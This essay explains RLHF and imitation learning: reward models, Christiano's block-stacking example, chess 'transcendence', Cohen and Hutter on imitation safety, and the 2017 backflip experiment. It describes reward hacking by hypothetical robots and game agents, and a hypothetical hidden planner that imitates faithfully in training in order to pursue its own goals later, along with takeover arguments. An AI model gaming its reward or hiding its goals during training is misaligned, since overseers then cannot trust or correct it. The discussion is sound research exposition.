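# Learning goals from human preferences: teaching by non-experts, and whether the result can exceed demonstrations

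## Three ways to tell a machine what you want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of this behaviour, usually two at a time, and say which they prefer. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the network scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and AI companies now use it to train chat assistants.

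The person giving feedback has to recognize good work, but does not have to be able to do the task or define good performance in code. For the same reason, the method might produce a system that does the task better than the people who demonstrated it, which is hard to achieve by only copying their demonstrations. How often this has happened is hard to judge because researchers have used "non-expert" for several kinds of people and "better" for several kinds of result.

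In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action or word. A *reward function* scores behaviour with a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise that number. A video game's score can serve as the reward function, but nobody has written one for most of the things people want done.

### Tidying a table

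*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table as an example of a task with no obvious reward function. A programmer would have to define "tidy" in terms of the robot's sensor data, as a formula over camera pixels and joint angles. If the formula simply awarded a point for every object that left the tabletop, a robot could get full marks by sweeping the dishes onto the floor.

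This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what people wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its vision or cover the spill. It might also knock over a vase because the direct route is faster and the designer didn't think to deduct points for broken vases. The designer can add that deduction, but an office holds many other things a robot could break. Even a small simplification of the reward can rank outcomes in the wrong order. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, respectively. A robot using a simplified reward wrongly prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen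 alone. Writing a reward therefore takes both programming skill and the foresight to close loopholes before the robot finds them.

The second option is to show the robot what to do. Someone clears the table a few dozen times by steering the arm remotely, while a computer records the arm's sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. Each recorded run is a *demonstration*. The most direct way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did. For language models, where the demonstrations are answers written by people, this is called supervised fine-tuning. A less direct way is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function the person seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy on it. The inference needs some extra assumption, because a reward that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any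 behaviour.

Demonstrating takes no programming, but the person has to be able to do the task with the robot's body. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) mentions machines with too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, and tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, that only a trained operator can demonstrate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes inverse reinforcement learning as starting from a demonstration that is assumed to be optimal. Under that assumption, no policy the machine builds can do better than the demonstration.

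Judging requires less of the person. The robot makes its own attempts at the table, and the person watches two of them and says which went better, which is called a *preference comparison*. Knox and Stone argue that a person who can assess the overall quality of the behaviour can give useful feedback however hard the task is to perform. But judging is not always easier. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asks students whether it is easier to write a good example or to choose between a good one and a bad one, then shows them two machine-written poems about an optimistic goldfish that are not that easy to choose between.

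Judging is weaker than demonstrating in one respect, because the person can only react to what the robot happens to do. An arm that starts out moving at random will mostly flail, which gives the person little basis for preferring one attempt to another. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had this problem with simulated wheeled robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. Randomly generated policies were mostly too dull to rank, so the researchers chose the first pair for variety.

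### From comparisons to a reward

A system learning by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody is going to watch all of it. RLHF therefore puts a substitute between the person and the robot. The person compares a modest number of attempts, and a network called the *reward model* learns to predict those comparisons. Its score then serves as the reward for the rest of the practice. (With language models, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.)

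To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, builds it up from a simple idea. Each item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Neural networks naturally output any number, negative ones included, so the strength becomes exp(r), where r is the network's score. The result is:

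P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 3 to a table with the plates stacked and 2 to one with the plates pushed aside. Exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, so the model predicts that judges will choose the stacked plates 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%, of the time. A difference of 2 between the scores would raise this to 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts in the same way how often one will beat the other.

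Training uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to scores. The computer starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts the network to make the person's actual choice more probable. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen item one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

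The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so if the tables score 103 and 102, or −7 and −8, it is still 73%. Comparisons therefore determine the gaps between rewards but leave the zero point arbitrary. A positive score does not mean "good", and the higher-scoring of two tables may still be a mess. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the rewards to average zero before training on them. For language models, each prompt can have its own zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a proof that shifting all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore give no basis for ranking an answer about chemistry against a poem.

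How *strongly* people prefer one option over another is also hard to recover. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. With many judgements of the same pair, a 95–5 split would imply a big gap and a 55–45 split a small one, but with only one judgement per pair, the model has to estimate the gap by generalising from other comparisons. The size of the gap matters when a system must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster. To estimate it, they use side information such as response time, since quick answers often mean strong preferences. On artificial data with simulated response times, their method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the standard one.

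Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems right. The formula implies that judges hardly ever err when one option is much better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probabilities at 95%.

### Which non-expert, and better than what?

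Christiano and colleagues set out four aims in 2017, including teaching by non-experts. "Non-expert" can mean someone who lacks any of three skills.

In the mildest sense, a non-expert is someone who cannot *program a reward*, which is true of most people. Others cannot *perform the task*. They could not steer the robot arm well enough to clear the table, though they can see when it has done so. Still others cannot *judge the task as a specialist would*. A householder may be delighted with a gleaming antique table and not know that the robot has stripped its varnish. Learning from judgements gets round the first two gaps but not the third, because the judge's oversights carry over into the reward model. The word "expert" in a paper is a poor guide to which of these abilities the judge has. Akrour and colleagues call their judge an "expert" throughout, but their 2012 paper describes someone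 who can neither design a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour, and is "only able to judge and rank" what the machine does.

"Exceeding the demonstrations" is also ambiguous, because it can mean beating the average demonstration or beating the best one. Suppose three people demonstrate a task and score 10, 20 and 60. A policy that scores 40 beats the average of 30 but falls well short of the best. The average is fairly easy to beat, since an engineer could discard the two weak demonstrations and copy the third. To beat the best demonstration, the policy has to do something that nobody showed the machine.

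A bowling experiment from *Deep TAMER* (2017) shows how much the choice of method matters. Nine people each played two games of Atari bowling and then spent 15 minutes training a program by giving it feedback as it played. All nine programs matched or beat their own trainer's average score over those two games, which the trainer had played partly to get to know the game. Those games were not demonstrations in the strict sense, because the programs learned from feedback and did not copy them.

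The bowling study used the game score, which is objective and easy to collect but exists only where someone has already written a reward function. Elsewhere, "better" has to mean that people prefer the result, so it matters who judges. If the judges also trained the system, a win shows that it learned to please them, including their quirks and blind spots. Independent experts cost more but provide a stronger test, because they might notice flaws hidden by surface polish.

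### Before 2017

The 2009 paper by Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Trainers watched a program play and pressed one key for approval or another for disapproval. The program learned to predict their reactions and took whichever action it expected them to like most. The two tasks were Tetris and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program a computer. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers without a computer-science background to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of real training. In Mountain Car, the four trainers with no computer-science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. In Tetris, the programs were clearing about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the strongest automatic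 methods had learned nothing. Human feedback made early learning faster, but the automatic methods eventually scored far higher, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after practising alone for thousands of games.

Akrour and colleagues used rankings instead of approval keys. In their 2011 paper, a simulated robot shows a behaviour and the judge ranks it against earlier ones. The tasks were reaching the far end of a maze and getting two robots to explore an arena together. The maze robot reached the end after showing the judge 39 behaviours on average, against 140 for a version that used the rankings directly without learning to predict them. In the 2012 follow-up, the judge said only whether each new attempt beat the best so far. On Mountain Car and a toy model of cancer treatment, where the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year, the learner needed about 15 such answers to match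 inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had the judge compare pairs of brief clips that begin in the same situation, rather than whole attempts. Their four tasks were standard small benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or keeping a bicycle upright. No person did any judging in either group's experiments; a few lines of code stood in for the human. Wilson and colleagues' code favoured whichever clip looked more like the behaviour of a target policy they had designed by hand, so the learner could at best match that policy.

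## Copying a person who stacks blocks: what imitation can and cannot do

In a short blog essay, *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from preferences, disputed that copying a person guarantees safety. The apparent guarantee is that a system that only does what it predicts a person would do should never do anything the person wouldn't. The essay probably dates from September 2015 or shortly before, since Taylor et al. (2016) date its sequel to 19 September 2015.

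In Christiano's example, a person tries to teach a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. Most people would say it should stack slowly. But slow stacking never appears in the demonstrations, while collapses make up 5% of them. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

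### Working out the best copy

The essay gives no figures for this calculation. Each trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse, and the person's probabilities for these are 95%, 0% and 5%. The robot never makes a fast stack, but it can divide its trials between slow stacks and collapses in any proportion. The simplest measure of similarity is the chance that the person and the robot get the same result on a given trial. Their results can match only when both stacks collapse, so that chance is 5% times the robot's failure rate, and it is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails.

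Researchers more often use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of the robot from the person is the average, over the robot's outcomes, of the logarithm of the robot's probability divided by the person's. If the robot always fails and the person fails 5% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot stacks slowly even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. The divergence of the person from the robot, which averages over the person's outcomes instead, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person makes fast stacks and the robot can't.

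The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with an even mixture of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviours to ln 2 (about 0.693) for behaviours that do not overlap.

| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person | KL divergence, averaged over the robot's outcomes | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.593 |
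| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 0.658 |
| Never fails | 0% | infinite | 0.693 |

A robot that never fails, which is what people would actually want, gets the worst possible score on all three measures. Some measures are less perverse, such as how often a judge who sees one trial correctly guesses whether the person or the robot did it. The judge will be right at most 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails only 5% of the time, so even this measure gives no reason to prefer the more useful robot.

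Behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence averaged over the person's outcomes. Here that divergence is infinite for every policy the robot could follow, so it can't be used to choose between them. If the robot could make a fast stack at most 1% of the time, the divergence could be finite, and the best policy would make fast stacks 1% of the time and knock the pile over the other 99%. The demonstrations contain no slow stacks, so moving any probability to slow stacks would increase the divergence.

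All this depends on the robot being unable to do what the person does, for example because its arm is too slow. Sometimes the demonstrator can avoid that problem by controlling the robot remotely, so that the demonstrations use the robot's own body. Even then, the network may be too small to represent the person's skill, there may be too few demonstrations, or training may get stuck on a mediocre solution. Christiano expects most realistic systems to fall short of an exact copy in any complex domain.

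Preference comparisons avoid this difficulty. A person who compares a slow stack with a collapse picks the slow stack every time, so a robot trained with RLHF learns to stack slowly on every trial. If its slow stacks never collapse, the robot exceeds its teacher's demonstrations in reliability (100% success against 95%) but not in speed, since it takes more than three times as long.

A different measure of similarity would also work if it counted a slow stack as close to the demonstration and a collapse as far from it. But somebody has to decide that speed matters less than whether the stack stands up, and that is a judgement about the task, much like the one the person makes in the comparison.

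Christiano concluded that falling back on maximisation is sensible. A system could infer a reward from the demonstrations, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Maximisation also has problems, such as reward hacking, so Christiano tried to repair imitation too. In the sequel, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person changes how they do the task to make it easier to copy. A second AI system watches the person and the robot and guesses which is which. The robot tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the robot while still always completing the task. In the blocks example, the person would learn to take 10 seconds to stack the blocks, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt.

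Christiano illustrates a limit of this repair with a person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl. Both can cross the room, but neither can do it the other's way. The repair also requires more of the demonstrator than ordinary teaching does, because the demonstrator must be able to do the task in the robot's style. That makes it a poor fit for the non-experts that learning from preferences was supposed to help.

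### Small mistakes over a long task

Even if the robot has no such handicap and learns to predict the person's actions almost perfectly, behavioural cloning has a weakness on long tasks. The demonstrations contain only situations that a competent person gets into. If the robot's gripper drifts by a centimetre, it may be somewhere the person never was, with no example of how to get back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and it drifts further.

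*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) summarises a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. A copy that errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own situations can lose an amount of order εH² over a task of H steps. To see where the square comes from, suppose each step is worth one point. The chance of making the first mistake at any particular step is at most ε, and in the worst case that mistake ruins that step and every later one. A mistake at the first step then loses H points, one at the second loses H − 1, and so on down to 1. Multiplying the sum of these losses by ε gives εH(H + 1)/2.

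A robot that makes one mistake per 10,000 steps loses at most about half a point out of 100 on a 100-step task. On a 1,000-step task, it can lose about 50 points out of 1,000, a hundred times as much for a task ten times as long. If it could recover at once from each mistake, it would lose only a tenth of a point on the longer task.

One remedy is to let the robot act and have the demonstrator say what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Where mistakes can be recovered from, the loss then grows in proportion to H rather than H². But the demonstrator has to know how to perform the task even from awkward positions they would never have reached themselves. The remedy also isn't guaranteed to work. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation algorithm can improve on H² growth, even if it can query the demonstrator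 as it goes.

Newer results are more favourable to behavioural cloning, at least for modern neural networks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the demonstrator's actions. The logarithms for the steps add up to the logarithm for the whole run, so the training fits entire runs and not just isolated choices. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, this limits the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, and the limit doesn't depend on the run's length. A departure loses at most H points, so the number of points lost grows with H rather than H². The result requires a single network to handle all the steps. If the learner has to work out a separate rule for each step, the points lost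 grow with H² again.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, scaling rewards so that long and short tasks were comparable. The copy did not fall further behind the demonstrator as tasks got longer, and in Beam Rider the gap shrank slightly. But their main analysis assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, an assumption that Christiano's slow robot violates by design.

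Robots also have to choose continuous quantities, such as joint angles, where a copy is rarely exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes such problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the copy is as accurate as possible on the demonstrator's own runs. Longer demonstrations don't help. These are constructed worst cases, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, shows that imitation can work better in practice. Still, they show that a nearly perfect copy isn't guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the original.

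### Copies that beat their sources

All of these bounds concern how far a copy falls short of its source. In 2018, researchers working on Atari games made the stronger claim that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance, but chess provides a counterexample.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks never saw a board or the rules. Each learned only from games between players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against a standard chess program at three strengths. The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. This is a large margin over the players in the 1000 group, since someone rated 450 points above an opponent should score more than 90%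 of the available points in their games.

The improvement depends on a setting called the *sampling temperature*, which controls how the network turns its predictions into moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, while close to 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are split evenly among six different mistakes. At temperature 1, the copy finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players. Near 0, it finds that move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players.

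They also prove that a perfect copy at temperature 1 can't beat its best source if all the sources face the same situations equally often. The copy's choices are then an average of the sources' choices, so its expected score is an average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. In the experiment, too, the networks passed their ceilings only at low temperatures.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made little difference in most positions. The average chance of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program, rose by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. This is consistent with a weak player who plays reasonably until one blunder loses the game.

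The network trained on games under a rating ceiling of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that random errors do not account for the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. If most players at a level miss the same idea, a majority vote among them will choose the mistake. Players' moves varied less in games under the 1500 ceiling than in games under the lower ones, which gives this explanation some support. However, the researchers could measure variety only in positions that many games share, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

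Voting, or choosing the most common action in the demonstrations, would also help in some block-stacking cases. A robot that is as fast as the person and copies at low temperature would always choose the action the person takes 95% of the time. It would never drop the pile, so it would do better than its only teacher by avoiding the teacher's mistakes. Christiano's slow robot would not benefit, because none of the demonstrations show slow stacking.

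A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a copy can outperform all its sources. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, through the same averaging as in chess.

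Averaging fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model trained on everyone's legal writing mainly imitates lawyers. In the simulation, a model trained on experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they strongly tended to stick to their subjects. A chatbot that can discuss both law and cryptography exceeds each of its sources in breadth, even if it is no better at law than the lawyers.

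The hardest questions are those that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert may know the town where a person was born, while another knows that town's mayor. Models that had to name the mayor directly got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

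So the 2018 claim is too strong as a general rule. A learner that imitates people can do much better than the best of them if their errors differ or their knowledge is complementary. In the chess case, though, it does so by more consistently making the moves that people already favour, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it finds solutions a human expert could not. To go beyond what its demonstrators can do, a learner needs some information about what makes behaviour good, such as a ranking of the demonstrations from which it can infer a reward.

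### Is copying the safer aim?

Being limited to human behavior might be an advantage. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than human-like.

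Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments for the opposite view. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) is the source of one of them. It points out that a good imitator of human decisions has to learn something like the planning behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry, the system might learn to plan without limits, because that is a simpler idea than planning as a human would. They answer that no human in the data plans by first taking over the world, and that a system capable of doing so should be able to notice that the humans don't. Cohen had made much the same reply in a 2019 online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, where Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't fully convinced. Krueger suggested that neural networks may learn in leaps, and pick up planning some time before they pick up its human limits.

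Another of the six is about a hidden planner inside the network, which would imitate people faithfully during training so that it could pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would not make the imitation more accurate. It would only approve what another part of the network had worked out, and "a rock could do that", so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on how the network is built.

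The whole case depends on the imitation being good. Christiano concluded in *Against mimicry* that an inexact copy is not guaranteed to do only what the person would do. Cohen replied in 2019 that the block-stacking robot fails only because it has too little data or approximates the ideal predictor badly, and that a proper predictor would learn every human ability that it is able to learn.

The arithmetic supports Christiano on the narrow point about guarantees. If a policy copies a person perfectly 99% of the time and does something no person would do the other 1%, the divergence that behavioural cloning minimises is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Training therefore penalises rare inhuman actions very lightly. A system trained only to minimise the divergence averaged over its own outcomes would never take those actions, but that system knocks over the blocks every time. Still, Cohen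 and Hutter need much less than a guarantee. Taking over the world would require a long series of coordinated actions, and occasional random errors are unlikely to produce such a series.

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observes that object recognition, translation and speech transcription systems all learn by copying people. In his view, the problem with scaling up such methods is that "they may simply stop working", not that they will become dangerous, and developers will replace or supplement them when that happens.

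If so, the safety of a pure imitator matters less than the safety of what people would use in its place. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation is probably false for equally useful models, but calls the question complicated and the answer uncertain. Christiano suspects that the differences are small and that only experiments can settle them. The condition of equal usefulness matters because a plain copy of a person may be safer than a system trained to maximise approval but also less useful. A fair comparison therefore has to include whatever developers would add to the copy to make it as useful.

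In 2019, Cohen proposed running very many copies of a group of humans, at much faster than human speed, and using them to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. One commenter objected that the dangerous AI would arrive first, because copies accurate enough to be safe would take more data and computing power than a dangerous reinforcement learner, which could ignore every human quirk that didn't affect its goal. Cohen accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less data and computing power for tasks like chess, which don't require modeling people, but doubted that this held for taking over the world, since a system would have to predict how people would try to stop it.

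## The 2017 backflip experiment and the original rationale

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind announced that they had taught a simulated robot to do backflips. A person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips of the robot, picking the clip in each pair that was closer to a backflip. Nobody demonstrated a backflip or gave the robot a reward function for one.

In the paper behind the announcement, Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues had five years earlier, but on a larger scale. The earlier tasks had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and depended on features that a programmer had picked by hand. The 2017 robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari programs worked from the pixels on the screen. NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews. One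 reviewer called the method a trivial extension of existing ones, while another expected it to get a lot of attention.

### Four aims

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would:

1. solve tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it;
2. let non-experts do the teaching;
3. work on large problems;
4. need little of people's time.

Their example for the first aim is a robot with many moving parts and a body very unlike a human's. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot from their experiments, fits this description. A person could show a human-shaped robot how to wave by waving, but nobody can show Ant how to walk by walking. The demonstrator would have to control all of its joints at once, making a new decision at least ten times a second. Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both start from demonstrations, so they are little use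 here, but anyone can see whether Ant is walking or lying on its back.

The last two aims are about how much human time training takes. In some earlier experiments, the program learned only while its human trainer was giving feedback. An Atari run in the 2017 paper lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, and the judges saw about 5 hours of it.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, why the goals had to come from people. A chess program can practise through millions of games unsupervised because a short script can check for checkmate. Nobody can write a short script to check whether someone is a good personal assistant, who should make the user's life easier without passing private information to the user's boss.

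### How the training worked

Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acted in the simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.
2. Software cut clips from this behaviour, chose pairs of them and sent the pairs to a person.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and its updated scores went back to the first process.

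The reward used to train the policy changed as the person answered more questions, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can cope with such changes.

Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie trained the reward model towards a 50–50 prediction, and the software discarded pairs that the person couldn't judge. Contractors usually answered in 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers found that a longer clip was more useful than a shorter one but less useful per frame, and that with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, in which the judge ranked whole attempts, with less than ten times as much human time.

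The reward model scored every moment of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the two clips' total scores into a prediction of which one the person would choose. The person never said which moment of a clip mattered, so the model had to infer this from what the preferred clips had in common.

The assumption that one answer in ten is random limits the effect of a person pressing the wrong key. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other. Without the assumption, the loss for that answer would be about 10, and it would grow with the gap. The assumption gives every answer a predicted probability of at least 5%, which caps the loss for any single answer at ln 20, or about 3.

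The experiment used three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the policy learned from the average of their outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The person would probably see a pair if the models gave the left clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred, but probably not if all three gave it 80%.

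On some tasks, this method gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an outsider's eight-month side project to rebuild the system. In the notes to the resulting code, *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz also reports that random pairs seemed more likely to lead to success. Rahtz suggests this may be because the models disagree most about strange clips, which leaves too few questions for ordinary ones.

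The person answered most often near the start of training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons were between clips of an untrained policy moving at random. In Atari, the person first judged 500 such pairs. The rate of questions then fell to half its initial level over the first 5 million steps and to about a tenth by 45 million.

The researchers also had to remove hints about the goal. A standard walking task restarts when the robot falls over, for example, so a program could learn that falling is bad without any feedback. They removed these restarts and blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

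### Nearly as good as the true reward

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid the reward from the program and used it only to score the results. For comparison, they also trained some programs by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and others on answers from code that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

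The stated aim of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with much less information, "not to outperform" it. The experiments used no demonstrations, so their results can't show whether RLHF exceeds demonstrations.

With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the code's to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were clearly better. The researchers had told the judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this apparently helped it learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

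The results for the Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Human feedback did best on Enduro, a driving game in which the player tries to overtake other cars. A program that starts by steering at random hardly ever overtakes anything, so the game's score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the program could start improving long before it first overtook one. It beat the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm the researchers were using and did about as well as DQN, another well-known algorithm. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), calls the Enduro results superhuman, but no human player had demonstrated the game to the program, so it had no demonstrations to exceed.

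The robots did slightly better with 1,400 answers from the code than with the true reward. One of the NIPS reviewers found this hard to believe and wanted a more rigorous analysis. The code's answers contain no information that isn't already in the true reward, so the reviewer expected them to give strictly worse results. The researchers suggested that the learned reward could still be easier to learn from, because the reward model gives some credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Rahtz saw possible signs of this in Pong, a simple table-tennis game. A reward model trained only on the code's answers seemed to give a little credit each time the paddle hit the ball, although the game awards points only when someone misses.

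The system did badly on two games, Qbert and Breakout. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers thought short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break blocks, the program never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even when code supplied perfect answers. It reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, so Leike and colleagues were a little harsh to say that the system "failed to work at all" on both games.

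Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. Reinforcement learning was erratic. For example, a setup that Rahtz had used successfully on a very easy task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, succeeded in only one of three further runs. The good results on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert could therefore be partly due to chance.

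The method met its aim of being economical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons took about 5 hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, they saw little to gain from reducing the amount of feedback much further.

### Why the feedback had to continue

The researchers also tried asking all the questions at the beginning and then leaving the program to practise alone. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played endless rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

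Human error can't explain this, because code answered the questions in this test, always correctly. A more likely cause is that the early clips showed too little of the game. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and almost never scores, so its clips mostly show it either losing a point or not losing one. A reward model can learn from them that letting the ball past is bad, but it has few chances to learn that scoring is good.

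With practice, the policy reaches situations that none of those clips showed, such as long rallies. The reward model still scores them, but nobody checks the scores. Leike and colleagues explain that these scores can be too high, which encourages the policy to seek out the situations that the model overrates.

Continued feedback corrects this. Once the policy starts playing long rallies, the person will eventually compare a clip of a rally with a clip of a winning shot and pick the winning shot. The reward model then lowers its score for rallying relative to winning, and the policy shifts toward winning shots. This is why people compared clips throughout training rather than only before it.

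### The backflip and its rival

The benchmark tasks all had reward functions, but the method was meant for tasks without one, so the researchers also tried three new behaviours. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although it had trouble when the background changed.

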